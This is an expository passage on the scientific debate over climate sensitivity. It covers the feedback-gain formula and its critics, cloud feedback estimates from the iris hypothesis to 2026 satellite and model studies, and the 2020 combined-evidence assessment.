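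The shift of the peak is real, but how well the tail persists depends on the starting value of σ. Halving σ from 0.20 to 0.10 lowers the chance above 4.5 °C only from 31 to 20 percent, which fits their description, but halving it from 0.13 to 0.065 lowers that chance by more than half, which does not. Roe and Armour also accused Hannart and colleagues of overreaching by dismissing the 2007 analysis as an artefact with no connection to climate. Hannart and colleagues had said this only of the insensitivity conclusion, and had fully accepted the amplification.

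Hannart and colleagues were right about the claim as Roe and Baker first made it, because if σ shrinks, the envelope of climate sensitivity shrinks at least in proportion. Roe and Armour were right that the envelope stays lopsided and that removing high values takes a large cut in σ. How far research could reduce σ depends on physics, and neither side's algebra could settle that. Roe and Baker used feedback values from Soden and Held and from Colman. In Soden and Held's set, halving the total spread through better knowledge of clouds alone would mean cutting the cloud spread from 0.12 to about 0.05. In Colman's set this would be impossible, since perfect knowledge of clouds would still leave a spread of 0.085 from the other feedbacks.

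Roe and Armour thought progress would come from combining several separate estimates, and from comparing models with observations region by region and over time. They warned that it is hard to establish objectively how independent the estimates are. They thought further measurement of the global energy balance was unpromising.

### Does the formula hold near f = 1?

Ilya Zaliapin, a mathematician at the University of Nevada, and Michael Ghil, a climate physicist in Paris and Los Angeles, challenged the gain formula itself, which the discussion so far has taken for granted. In *Another look at climate sensitivity* (2010), they argued that Roe and Baker had used a straight-line approximation where it fails.

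The approximation assumes that the planet's extra heat loss is proportional to the warming. The true relation is a curve, and for a small enough warming the start of any smooth curve looks straight. Keeping the next term gives

3.3 × (1 − f) × ΔT + a × ΔT² = 4

The 4 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide and 3.3 is the heat loss per degree without feedbacks, both in watts per square metre. The number a measures how much the curve bends. The equation reduces to the gain formula if a is zero, but if a is positive, the planet loses more heat for each extra degree as it warms. When f is far below 1, the squared term hardly matters. As f approaches 1, the first term vanishes and only the squared term is left to balance the forcing, so the warming approaches √(4/a) instead of infinity. That limit is 6.3 °C for a = 0.1 and 2 °C for a = 1.

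Roe and Baker had concluded in their 2007 supplement that a realistic bend in the curve makes little difference. Zaliapin and Ghil found a flaw in their calculation. In the squared term, Roe and Baker had replaced one of the two factors of ΔT with a constant, the reference warming. This made the equation linear again, with its own value of f at which the warming becomes infinite, whereas a quadratic equation has no such value.

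Zaliapin and Ghil also offered a different account of when a climate is hard to predict. In a classic simple model that balances absorbed sunlight against emitted heat and includes reflective ice, the Earth has three possible steady states, two of them stable. At certain thresholds, called tipping points, a stable state disappears and the climate moves to the other one. They argued that a small disturbance can cause a large response only at or near such a threshold, and that elsewhere there is no intrinsic barrier to prediction.

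James Annan, who had already criticised the 2007 paper, wrote a blog post with the same title as *Another look at climate sensitivity* (2010). He called the point about the squared term startlingly simple and elegant, but he was not sure how much it mattered, because sensitivity can still be high if the bend in the curve is small.

In *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, Roe and Baker (2011) conceded that the algebra was "trivially correct" but collected twelve estimates of a from eight published modelling studies, which ranged from about −0.06 to 0.06 watts per square metre per degree squared. Zaliapin and Ghil had drawn their curves for a = 0.1, 1 and 10. Roe and Baker said that a would have to be almost ten times larger than the models suggest to change the shape of the distribution noticeably, and that the straight-line version fitted the climateprediction.net results best.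 Four of the twelve estimates were negative, and negative values make the distribution more lopsided.

The "almost ten times" figure is inconsistent with Roe's other paper of the same year, in which Roe and Armour ran the same test. They found that a = 0.06 lowers the asymmetry score from 4.0 to 2.8, and that a = 0.11 lowers it to 2.0 and eliminates warming above about 8 °C. The value 0.11 is less than twice the top of the model range, yet it would do as much as halving σ. They still judged the effect on the distribution small across the range that models support.

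In *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment*, Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) withdrew their main complaint, that Roe and Baker had passed off a linear study as an analysis of nonlinear feedbacks. They accepted that Roe and Baker had openly assumed a straight-line relation for the whole range of warming, but still doubted that anyone could rely on such a relation over 7 or 8 °C. They also said that Roe and Baker had the wrong formula for *a*, because it counted the change in the feedbacks with temperature but left out the curvature of the Earth's heat emission. This omission looks modest, since for a planet radiating like a body at 255 kelvin, the Earth's effective temperature, the missing part is about +0.02, a third of the largest value in the table.

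Their remaining objection was to the bell curve assumed for f. The lopsided result needs a spread of f that is both broad and roughly symmetrical, and they saw no reason to expect one. The usual justification, that f is a sum of many separate feedbacks, fails if f comes instead from a few interacting processes. If the distribution of f had its long side towards low values, it would not give a long tail of high warming. They added that fitting a curve to model results does not identify its physical cause. They were most troubled by how others had used the 2007 paper, citing Allen and Frame's "Call Off the Quest" as an example, and insisted that the search for a reliable value should go on.

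The exchange leaves the case for a strict fat tail weak. The gain formula is unreliable near f = 1, where a nonlinearity too small to matter elsewhere determines the result. Even a = 0.06 would cap the warming at about 8 °C. But the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C depends little on values of f so close to 1, and with the model estimates of a, the distribution still has a long upper side in that range.

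### Feedbacks that strengthen with warming

The sign of a turned out to matter more than either side had suggested. If a is negative, the planet sheds heat less readily as it warms, and the squared term makes the climate less stable. At a = −0.06, the lowest value in Roe and Baker's table, the equation has a solution only for f below about 0.7. Above that, a single doubling of carbon dioxide would leave the planet with no nearby balance point, and it would keep warming until something outside the equation stopped it. Under the gain formula, a planet with f of about 0.7 would settle after warming by about 4 °C.

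In *Feedback temperature dependence determines the risk of high warming* (2015), Jonah Bloch-Johnson, Raymond Pierrehumbert and Dorian Abbot studied this case with a simple energy-balance model whose feedback changes with temperature. They took its values from physical arguments and large climate models. Where feedbacks strengthen with warming, the Earth becomes more sensitive as it warms, which makes it warmer still. For some reasonable values, the modeled Earth jumps to a warmer state after only one or two doublings of carbon dioxide. They concluded that the straight-line approximation breaks down in the long tail, as Zaliapin and Ghil had said, but that the error is probably in the opposite direction, so studies relying on the approximation underestimate the risk of high warming.

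More recent models also suggest that nonlinearity increases warming. *Climate sensitivity increases under higher CO2 levels due to feedback temperature dependence* (Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues, 2021) compares 14 climate models at different concentrations of carbon dioxide. In 13 of them, each further doubling caused more warming than the last. Feedbacks that strengthen with warming explained most of the increase, and clouds drove the largest increases. Because these results come from models, and mostly from concentrations above a single doubling, they are more relevant to the danger of very high emissions than to the likely range of climate sensitivity. They still weaken the hope that nonlinearity will lower the upper end of that range.

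### How long high warming takes

Allen and Frame had relied on the fact that a highly sensitive planet takes longer to reach its full warming. In 2009, Marcia Baker and Roe worked out what this means for forecasts in *The Shape of Things to Come: Why Is Climate Change So Predictable?* In 2013, Roe and the economist Yoram Bauman built on this work in *Climate sensitivity: should the climate tail wag the policy dog?*

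The delay has two causes, whose effects multiply. A planet with strong positive feedbacks loses little extra heat for each degree it warms, so it takes longer to restore its balance. Heat also mixes down into the ocean to a depth that grows with the square root of time, so the longer the adjustment lasts, the more water has to warm. If the adjustment time t is proportional to both the sensitivity and the depth of water involved, it grows as sensitivity × √t, and therefore as the square of the sensitivity. James Hansen's group had derived this relationship in 1985. In Roe and Bauman's illustration, a planet with a sensitivity of 1.5 °C needs 50 years to complete about 63 percent of its warming, and one with a sensitivity of 15 °C needs 5,000. By the same rule, a sensitivity of 3 °C takes 200 years and one of 6 °C takes 800.

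A more sensitive planet takes longer to reach its full warming, but it does not warm more slowly in degrees per decade. Bauman explained this to a puzzled reader of his website, Stand Up Economist. A planet with a sensitivity of 4 °C reaches its first degree of warming sooner than one with a sensitivity of 2 °C, but it takes longer to warm by the full 4 °C than the other takes to warm by the full 2 °C.

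Roe and Bauman quantified this with a simple model of a surface layer above a deep ocean. They doubled carbon dioxide instantly and gave f the usual mean of 0.65 and spread of 0.13. In the median case, warming was still below 3 °C after a thousand years. A case three standard deviations above the mean, with f at 1.04 and the planet on its way to runaway warming, took about 250 years to reach 6 °C. The distribution of warming starts symmetrical and grows lopsided over centuries. At any finite date it has an upper limit, because the planet can have gained only a limited amount of heat by then, so the fat tail exists only at equilibrium. This result holds whatever the shape of the feedback curve, so Zaliapin and Ghil's objection applies less to it than to the tail itself.

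A more realistic run combined past forcing with emissions that keep rising until 2100. The median warming in 2100 was 4 °C, with a range of about 3 to 8 °C for f within three standard deviations of its mean, and the distribution was not especially skewed. Warming of 8 °C in this run comes from a forcing about twice that of doubled carbon dioxide, and the fat tail contributes little. Warming over the coming century is easier to forecast than the final temperature because the possible temperature paths stay close together at first and the historical record already constrains them to the same starting point.

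Roe and Bauman put the forcing from greenhouse gases since pre-industrial times at about 2.9 watts per square metre, give or take 0.2, and the cooling from aerosols at about 1.3, give or take 0.5. The stronger the aerosol cooling has been, the weaker the net forcing, and the more sensitive the climate must be to have warmed as much as it has. High sensitivity therefore goes with low past forcing, and a model that combines high sensitivity with average forcing will warm too fast.

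The pairing also quantifies the IPCC's point that the historical record barely separates one high sensitivity from another. By Roe and Armour's method, sensitivities of 2 and 3 °C require net forcings of 1.41 and 0.94 watts per square metre, a gap of 0.47. Sensitivities of 6 and 8 °C require 0.47 and 0.35, a gap of 0.12. The uncertainty in the net forcing was 0.55, larger than the first gap and more than four times the second.

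Roe and Bauman used the delay to argue against Weitzman's view that the fat tail should dominate climate policy. For a single doubling of carbon dioxide, they calculated that people should give up less than 1 percent of their consumption to avoid the damage, even if 6 °C of warming would halve consumption. With rising emissions, the figure was around 40 percent under the same damage function and 0.3 percent under a milder one. They concluded that assumptions about damage and economic growth matter more than the tail.

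Their first result depends heavily on discounting. Their main case reduces the weight of future losses by 6 percent a year because it assumes people will be far richer, and at that rate a loss 250 years away counts for about one three-millionth of a loss today. Weitzman refused to rule out a rate near zero, at which slow warming would still count. The ocean delay determines when extreme warming could happen, but how much people should care about it now depends on the discount rate.

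### The range in 2013

Roe and Baker forecast in 2007 that the IPCC's next range would differ little from that year's 2 to 4.5 °C. Roe and Bauman repeated the forecast, writing that it seemed prudent to assume no substantial change in the estimates for the foreseeable future. Others thought the upper end had become hard to defend. Early in 2013, in *A Climate Sensitivity Tail*, dana1981 (2013), a contributor to the website Skeptical Science, quoted Annan as calling high sensitivity "increasingly untenable". Annan thought a value slightly under 2 °C far more plausible than anything above 4.5 °C, and criticised the IPCC for keeping the long tail of high values.

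The IPCC's report later that year gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The upper end was unchanged, and the lower end had returned to the value Charney's panel gave in 1979. At the end of 2014, Bloch-Johnson and Pierrehumbert (2014) introduced a talk titled *On Reducing the Uncertainty of High Climate Sensitivity* by noting that researchers were still debating whether they could reduce the uncertainty about values above 4.5 °C at all.

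The forecast came true, but the gain formula explains only part of the outcome. It explains well why the upper end has not fallen. At the lower end, the formula compresses uncertainty, so a small change in sensitivity corresponds to a large change in f. When the IPCC lowered its lower bound by half a degree, it widened the implied range of f by 60 percent and undid all the narrowing in f since 1979. The cause was greater disagreement among the lines of evidence about how strong the feedbacks are, not the formula.

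## The dispute over clouds, 2001 to 2026

Clouds contributed the largest spread to f in both sets of models that Roe and Baker used, partly because they affect the energy balance in two opposite ways. They reflect roughly 50 watts per square metre of sunlight, which cools the planet, and trap roughly 30 watts per square metre of infrared radiation, which warms it. The net effect today is a cooling of about 20 watts per square metre. The cloud feedback is the change in that net effect for each degree of warming. It is a small difference between large terms, so a modest error in either term can change its size or sign.

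If clouds reflected 1 percent less sunlight for each degree of warming and trapped as much heat as before, the feedback would be 0.5 watts per square metre per degree (W/m² per degree). Dividing this by 3.2 W/m² per degree, the planet's heat loss without feedbacks, gives a contribution of 0.16 to f. That is more than the spread of 0.13 that Roe and Baker assumed for all the feedbacks together.

Global climate models cannot settle the matter by calculating clouds directly, because they divide the atmosphere into boxes that are usually at least tens of kilometres wide, and most of the air motions that form clouds are smaller than a box. Each modelling group therefore writes approximate rules for clouds, and these rules differ between groups.

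### How clouds respond to warming

The best understood change is that high clouds rise. Tropical storms carry moist air up only as far as water vapour can still cool the surrounding air by radiating heat. In a warmer climate, the layer where this cooling happens deepens, and the cloud tops climb until they are at nearly the same temperature as before. They send little more heat to space even though the surface has warmed, so the planet sheds less heat than it would if the clouds had stayed at the same height. The idea goes back at least to a 1974 paper by Robert Cess. Satellites have since observed tropical high clouds rising in warm years, and every current climate model simulates the rise.

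Low clouds over the oceans matter more for the disagreement between models. They reflect a lot of sunlight but trap little heat, because their tops are nearly as warm as the sea. Warming tends to thin and break them up, partly by mixing in more dry air from above. But it also favours more cloud by strengthening the layer of warm air that caps these clouds and weakening the slow sinking of air from above. Researchers compare these effects in large-eddy simulations, which cover a small area at a resolution of about 10 metres and so calculate the main cloud-forming motions directly. In most of these simulations, cloud decreases overall, which lets in more sunlight and adds to the warming.

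Tropical storms also spread out at the top into broad sheets of ice cloud called anvils. A fresh, thick anvil reflects more energy than it traps, so it cools the planet. As it ages and thins, it lets nearly all sunlight through but still traps heat, so it warms the planet. A reduction in anvil area could therefore cool or warm the climate, depending on whether thin or thick cloud disappears.

Near the poles, warming turns some of the ice in low clouds to liquid. The same mass of water reflects more sunlight as many small droplets than as fewer large crystals, and liquid clouds lose less water as rain and snow. Brighter clouds would counteract the warming. Over land, relative humidity falls because land warms faster than the ocean that supplies its moisture, which reduces cloud cover. Low cloud over the mid-latitude oceans probably declines for much the same reasons as in the tropics.

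### The iris hypothesis

Lindzen, Chou and Hou (2001), in *Does the Earth Have an Adaptive Infrared Iris?*, proposed that anvils strongly limit warming. Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his team studied clouds over the Indo-Pacific Warm Pool, the world's largest body of warm water. According to NASA, they found that the amount of cirrus, or thin ice cloud, for each unit of storm cloud fell significantly as the sea grew warmer. They suggested that storms in warmer air turn more of their water into rain, leaving less to form anvils. A warmer Earth would then open a gap in its high clouds and let more infrared radiation out, which they compared to the iris of an eye adjusting to light.

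Skeptical Science's *Body of research undermines infrared iris hypothesis* quotes the hypothesis's estimated feedback factor of about −1.1, which its proponents said would more than cancel the positive feedbacks in the more sensitive models. If the other feedbacks add up to 0.65, the total becomes −0.45, and the gain formula gives a warming of 1.2/1.45, or about 0.8 °C, for doubled carbon dioxide. That is less than the 1.2 °C expected without feedbacks.

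Later research mostly supported the shrinking of anvils but not the strong cooling. A 2020 review by Sherwood and colleagues found no clear sign that storms would rain out more efficiently in a warmer climate. Another suggestion was that storms would cluster more, leaving the air around them drier and less cloudy, but fine-scale simulations did not show clustering increasing consistently with temperature. The most promising mechanism, proposed by Bony and colleagues in 2016, is that the upper atmosphere becomes more stable as it warms, so less air flows out of the storm tops and the anvils shrink.

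The net effect on radiation was harder to establish. Two satellite studies in 2002 found that changes in tropical high cloud slightly amplify warming, and one in 2011 found almost no effect. Lindzen and Yong-Sang Choi again argued for a strong cooling effect in 2011. Sherwood and colleagues gave most weight to a 2017 study by Williams and Pierrehumbert, which used the most accurate radiation measurements. It found that in warmer years the tropics had fewer deep storm clouds, and heat trapping fell slightly more than reflection of sunlight did. After removing the effect of rising cloud tops and converting to a global average, Sherwood and colleagues got −0.23 ± 0.08 W/m² per degree. The ± range covers only sampling error.

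Fine-scale simulations covering a limited area tended to produce less high cloud with warming, while those covering all or most of the globe produced little change or an increase. The increase depended heavily on how the model treated ice.

Sherwood and colleagues estimated the anvil feedback at −0.20 ± 0.20 W/m² per degree, a range that includes zero. They called it an order of magnitude smaller than Lindzen's group had proposed. In terms of f, the two values are about −0.06 and −1.1, so the difference is closer to a factor of 18. The idea that anvils shrink with warming had survived, but a negative feedback of that size would hardly change climate sensitivity.

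### The 2020 assessment of each cloud type

Sherwood and colleagues estimated the feedback from each type of cloud separately, because most of the evidence concerns particular types. The errors are one standard deviation.

| Change in clouds | Feedback (W/m² per degree) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High clouds rise | +0.20 ± 0.10 | Climate models, supported by theory and satellites |
| Tropical marine low cloud declines | +0.25 ± 0.16 | Satellites and large-eddy simulations |
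| Anvil area shrinks | −0.20 ± 0.20 | Satellites |
| Cloud over land declines | +0.08 ± 0.08 | Climate models |
| Mid-latitude marine low cloud declines | +0.12 ± 0.12 | Climate models and satellites |
| High-latitude low cloud brightens | 0.00 ± 0.10 | Satellites |
| Total | +0.45 ± 0.33 | |

The error on the total is calculated assuming that the separate errors are independent. A feedback of 0.45 means that clouds lose about 2 percent of their net cooling effect for each degree of warming. High and low clouds contribute about equally to the uncertainty, although low clouds had received much of the attention. The estimate of zero for high latitudes comes from two studies using data from the same satellite instruments, and their results imply −0.06 and +0.07.

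The tropical low-cloud figure shows how such estimates are made. Low clouds respond within hours or days to changes in the sea below and the air above, so satellites can record how they vary with temperature and the strength of the lid. Researchers then use climate models to estimate how those conditions will change. In a 2017 review, Klein and colleagues used this method to estimate a local feedback of 0.3 to 1.7 W/m² per degree. The regions with these clouds cover a quarter of the globe, which gives a global contribution of 0.25 ± 0.11. The large-eddy simulations gave a similar range.

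Sherwood and colleagues widened that error to 0.16 because they doubted that present-day variations are a perfect guide to long-term warming. They also widened the errors for land clouds (from 0.03 to 0.08), mid-latitude clouds (from 0.08 to 0.12) and anvils (from 0.08 to 0.20). With the narrower errors, the total error would be about ± 0.21, so roughly a third of the stated uncertainty is a margin for mistakes that the individual studies could not measure. That seems prudent, but it makes later studies without such a margin look more precise.

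Adding up separate cloud types also risks missing one. As a check, Sherwood and colleagues looked at how the whole planet's energy balance varies from year to year. Dessler had used this method to estimate a total cloud feedback of +0.49 ± 0.35 for 2000 to 2010, close to the total Sherwood and colleagues found. But over short periods, the results are sensitive to the years included. One estimate of the feedback parameter λ changed from −1.18 ± 0.58 for 2001 to 2013 to −0.27 ± 0.47 when the period was extended by two years.

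### The high-sensitivity models of 2019 and 2020

While Sherwood and colleagues were working, modelling groups released a new generation of models for CMIP6, the sixth round of a project in which they all run the same experiments. Across 27 of these models, climate sensitivity ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, exceeding 4.5 °C in ten. The average was higher than in the previous generation, though the rise was not statistically significant. Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of higher climate sensitivity in CMIP6 models*, traced the rise mostly to low clouds, mainly outside the tropics. The new models lost more low cloud as they warmed than the older ones did, and the remaining clouds gained less water.

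Part of the change probably came from an improvement in how models represented clouds. Many older models had too much ice and too little liquid water in their high-latitude clouds, so warming melted a lot of ice and brightened the clouds strongly. When researchers corrected the mixture to match observations, the clouds brightened much less, and Sherwood and colleagues thought something similar might have happened in some of the CMIP6 models. However, more realistic clouds do not guarantee a more realistic overall sensitivity, because the excess ice may have been offsetting some other error. In that case, correcting only the ice would make the overall sensitivity less accurate.

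In its 2021 report, the IPCC based its sensitivity range on knowledge of individual processes, the historical record and past climates, and did not use the models' own sensitivities as direct evidence. It also adjusted the models' projections of future warming to fit the warming observed so far and its own assessed sensitivity, which reduced the influence of the most sensitive models. Earlier reports had mostly taken the spread of models at face value. The change was sensible, because similar models that share the same cloud physics are not independent evidence.

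### Satellite estimates and a revised anvil

In 2021, Paulo Ceppi and Peer Nowack published an estimate of the feedback from all clouds worldwide in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They related about 20 years of satellite measurements of cloud radiation at each place to conditions such as surface temperature, humidity and the stability of the air across a wide area around it. Because these conditions tend to vary together, ordinary regression can give them very inaccurate weights. Ceppi and Nowack used ridge regression, which keeps the estimates stable by penalising large weights. They then multiplied the weights, which represent the observed response of clouds to each condition, by the changes in conditions that climate models project.

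The study covered in Tandon (2021), *Clouds study finds that low climate sensitivity is 'extremely unlikely'*, estimated cloud feedback at 0.43 ± 0.35 W/m² per degree. That 90 percent range is 35 percent narrower than the equivalent range in the 2020 assessment. The study put climate sensitivity at 3.2 °C, with a two-in-three chance of being between 2.6 and 4.2 °C and a 0.5 percent chance of being below 2 °C. Tapio Schneider, a climate scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who was not involved, welcomed the study but told Tandon that "cloud feedbacks are still too uncertain for comfort one way or another".

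Three years later, *Greater climate sensitivity implied by anvil cloud thinning* (Sokol, Wall and Hartmann, 2024) changed the anvil estimate. The study used 11 fine-scale models of a patch of tropical ocean, run with sea surfaces at 22, 27 and 32 °C. Earlier studies had often treated high clouds as having a fixed thickness, but this one sorted them by the mass of ice above each square metre. Clouds with more than 200 grams cool the planet on average, and thinner ones warm it.

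The thick clouds lost about 2 percent of their area per degree of warming, consistently across the models, while the thin clouds grew in about half the models and shrank in the rest. On average, the area of thick clouds, which cool the planet, declined, and that of thin clouds, which warm it, stayed about the same. The net effect amplified warming in eight of the 11 models. The global average feedback was +0.03 ± 0.06, replacing an earlier estimate of −0.20 ± 0.20. When Sokol and colleagues put the new value into the 2020 calculation, the median climate sensitivity rose from 3.1 to 3.4 °C and the chance of a sensitivity above 6 °C doubled. The likely range widened by about 10 percent, even though the anvil feedback had become less uncertain.

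The error of 0.06 is only the scatter among models with the same simple set-up, which has no continents or planetary-scale winds, so it probably understates the real uncertainty. The understatement matters little for the result, because Sokol and colleagues found that the shift came from the new central value and hardly depended on the error. The central value also has some support from observations. A 2025 study by Wilson Kemsley and colleagues used satellite data to estimate the effect of changes in the amount of high cloud, and found it close to neutral.

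Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026), in *Recent Cloud Controlling Factor Analyses Indicate Higher Climate Sensitivity*, then applied the regression method to high and low clouds separately, since different conditions control them. They estimated a total cloud feedback of 0.64 ± 0.32 W/m² per degree (90 percent range), with less than a 0.5 percent chance that clouds dampen warming. This estimate is near the top of the IPCC's likely range of 0.12 to 0.72. It is 0.19 higher than the 2020 assessment's, and high clouds account for slightly more of the increase than low clouds.

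Wilson Kemsley and colleagues used three methods to estimate climate sensitivity from the new cloud feedback, and the estimates depended on the method. The first two used the relationship between cloud feedback and sensitivity across 16 climate models, whose average sensitivity was already 4.1 °C. They gave 4.9 and 4.6 °C, each with a 90 percent range of about 1.5 °C either way. Repeating the second method with a broader set of 46 models, which averaged 3.5 °C, lowered the estimate to 3.7 °C. The third method put the new cloud feedback into the 2020 calculation alongside the other evidence, and gave 3.35 °C.

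The third method deserves the most weight. Relationships across a small group of models can arise by chance from which models are included. Sherwood and colleagues cite a test of five such relationships found in older models, four of which failed to predict sensitivity in the next generation of models. The results of all three methods do point in the same direction, upward.

The third result also illustrates amplification. Although the range for cloud feedback narrowed from ± 0.54 to ± 0.32, the 90 percent range of climate sensitivity widened slightly, from 2.26–4.70 °C to 2.46–4.98 °C. When Wilson Kemsley and colleagues kept their higher central value for cloud feedback but restored the old error, the sensitivity range was 2.69 °C wide instead of 2.52 °C. More precise knowledge of clouds therefore narrowed the range by only about 6 percent, and the stronger feedback widened it by more than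 that.

### The observed decline in low cloud

Satellites have recorded a decline in low cloud since the early 2000s, which raised the worry that the cloud feedback is stronger than models assume. *Emerging low-cloud feedback and adjustment in global satellite observations* (Ceppi, Wilson Kemsley and colleagues, 2026) found that, from July 2003 to June 2024, the loss of low cloud increased the sunlight absorbed by the Earth by 0.22 ± 0.07 watts per square metre per decade. This was half of the growth in the planet's energy imbalance (0.44 watts per square metre per decade).

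Warming is only one possible cause of the decline. Cloud droplets form on aerosol particles, so cleaner air makes clouds fewer or dimmer. Greenhouse gases also warm and dry the lower atmosphere directly, before the sea surface has responded. Using the regression method, Ceppi and colleagues attributed 0.09 watts per decade to the feedback, 0.05 to the direct effect of greenhouse gases, 0.03 to aerosols and 0.01 to natural variability, and could not explain the remaining 0.05. The feedback's share implies about 0.39 W/m² per degree, close to 0.41, the sum of the low-cloud types in the 2020 assessment if half of the land value belongs to low cloud.

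The observed decline therefore gives no reason to revise the low-cloud feedback sharply upward. But the evidence is weaker than that agreement suggests, because the error on natural variability's contribution is ± 0.08 watts per decade, nearly as large as the feedback's share. The size and even the sign of that contribution depend on which dataset researchers use for the strength of the warm lid over the clouds.

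Ceppi and colleagues also compared the trend with climate models driven by the observed weather conditions. The models gave 0.17 watts per decade on average, but their one-standard-deviation range, from −0.01 to +0.36, would fit almost any plausible trend. Ceppi's article for a general audience, *How declining cloudiness is accelerating global warming*, says the findings rule out low clouds as the reason models have underestimated the growth in the energy imbalance. The paper itself more cautiously says that the set of models is too small to test reliably for systematic bias.

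The direct effect of carbon dioxide and the feedback may also be less separate than the gain formula requires. Chammas, Wang and colleagues ran 7,083 fine-scale simulations of low clouds over the tropical Pacific for *High-resolution simulations reveal positive global warming feedback from Pacific low clouds* (2026). Warming the sea alone gave a feedback of only 0.14 W/m² per degree, because the surviving clouds held more water and grew brighter. Doubling carbon dioxide as well changed this little, but quadrupling it removed the brightening and raised the total response to 0.43. The interaction between warming and carbon dioxide matters less for a single doubling than for very high emissions.

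### How much of the uncertainty in f remains

Research has reduced the uncertainty about clouds since 2013, when the IPCC gave a 90 percent range of −0.2 to +2.0 W/m² per degree. Treated as a bell curve, that range corresponds to a spread in f of about 0.21 from clouds alone. By 2020 the spread had fallen to 0.10. That is only slightly below the 0.11 and 0.12 in the models that Roe and Baker used in 2007, but those numbers measured disagreement among models, while the 2020 figure allows for errors the models might share.

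The table below shows how each later estimate changes f. The other feedbacks and their errors come from the 2020 assessment. The last column shows the gain formula applied to a forcing of 4 watts per square metre, without evidence from past warming or past climates.

| Cloud estimate | Cloud feedback (± 1 standard deviation) | Mean of f | Spread of f from clouds | Total spread of f | Two-in-three range of warming (°C) |
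|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 0.45 ± 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 2.3–4.5 |
| Ceppi and Nowack, 2021 | 0.43 ± 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 2.4–4.1 |
| Sokol and colleagues, 2024 | 0.68 ± 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 2.8–5.7 |
| Wilson Kemsley and colleagues, 2026 | 0.64 ± 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Perfect knowledge of clouds | 0.45 ± 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.09 | 2.6–3.9 |

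The estimate by Wilson Kemsley and colleagues cuts the cloud error by about 40 percent, but would still leave four-fifths of the total spread in f. Clouds accounted for about 55 percent of the variance in 2020, and better knowledge of clouds does not reduce the errors in the other feedbacks. Water vapour and lapse rate, surface reflectivity, and changes in ozone and aerosols each have an error of 0.15 W/m² per degree. Even perfect knowledge of clouds would reduce the spread in f only to 0.09.

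The central value matters as much as the spread. If researchers knew for certain that the cloud feedback was 0.64 and not 0.45, the range in the last column would be 2.9 to 4.7 °C, nearly 40 percent wider than the 2.6 to 3.9 °C in the table's bottom row. Two of the three estimates since 2020 increased the mean of f, so better measurements of clouds have so far raised the range of warming more than they have narrowed it. This happened because of the direction of the revisions, and a downward revision would have narrowed the range quickly.

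Some of the remaining questions look answerable. Ceppi, Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues (2026), in *The Cloud Feedback Model Intercomparison Project (CFMIP) contribution to CMIP7*, regard the rise of high clouds as reasonably well understood and the evidence for a positive low-cloud feedback as strong. They list the area and thickness of high clouds, and the change from ice to liquid, among the open problems. The low-cloud feedback poses a different kind of difficulty because it depends on where the sea warms. Between 1980 and 2015 the western tropical Pacific warmed markedly and the eastern part hardly at all, which strengthened the temperature inversion above the eastern clouds. Tropical low cloud increased over that period even though the planet was warming.

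## How combined evidence narrowed the range in 2020, and whether it has held

The uneven warming of the Pacific also distorts another source of evidence, the global warming measured so far. If extra low cloud has been reflecting sunlight since 1980, the planet has warmed less than it otherwise would have, and estimates of climate sensitivity based on that warming will be too low. Every source of evidence has some weakness of this kind. Roe and Armour had expected progress to come from combining separate estimates, and in 2020 Sherwood and colleagues did this on a larger scale than anyone had before.

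James Annan and Julia Hargreaves had already combined evidence this way in *Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity* (2006). They used several estimates, each too imprecise to rule out high values by itself, and concluded that climate sensitivity had less than a 5 percent chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. Both joined the 2020 team of 25, as did Kyle Armour, who had defended Roe and Baker's paper after Annan attacked it.

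### Multiplying likelihoods

A likelihood measures how well each possible value of an unknown quantity fits a piece of evidence. If the feedback parameter λ were −0.5 W/m² per degree, for example, climate sensitivity would be 8 °C, and a researcher can calculate how probable the observed warming would be on such a planet. Repeating the calculation for every value of λ gives a curve. Sherwood and colleagues drew on three lines of evidence, namely the physics of individual feedbacks, the historical record since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. Their calculation is close to a simple product:

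p(λ | all evidence) ∝ p(λ | processes) × p(history | λ) × p(past climates | λ)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "proportional to". Because the terms multiply, a value of λ that fits one line of evidence badly stays improbable even if it fits the others well. Two lines of evidence that look inconsistent can still be combined sensibly. If one shows that climate sensitivity is above 3 °C and another that it is between 0 and 4 °C, the answer lies between 3 and 4 °C.

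The multiplication is valid only if the lines of evidence have independent errors. Sherwood and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer with a typical error of 2 °C. A second reading from an instrument that works on a different principle reduces the combined error to 1.4 °C. A second reading from the same thermometer adds nothing, because it repeats the error. With another thermometer from the same manufacturer, the gain depends on what causes their errors.

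The team used a computer to sample up to 20 billion combinations of feedbacks and forcings, and weighted each by how well it reproduced the evidence. They estimated the warming implied by the feedbacks of the first 150 years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide, not the eventual warming. In long model runs, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide averages about 6 percent more, so the two quantities are nearly interchangeable.

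### The three lines of evidence

Adding up the separate feedbacks, including those from clouds, gave a total of λ = −1.30 ± 0.44 W/m² per degree. By itself, this implies a median climate sensitivity of 3.1 °C and a 66 percent range of 2.3 to 4.6 °C. The spread in the feedback factor f is no smaller than Roe and Baker assumed in 2007, so this line of evidence alone would not have narrowed the range.

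The historical record is most useful for excluding low values. The planet has already warmed by about 1 °C in response to a forcing almost certainly smaller than that of doubled carbon dioxide, and it has not finished responding, so sensitivities below 1.2 °C are nearly impossible to reconcile with the record. The record does little to exclude high values. The best-fitting value is 3.8 °C, but every value from 1.9 °C to 20 °C or more has a likelihood at least a fifth as high.

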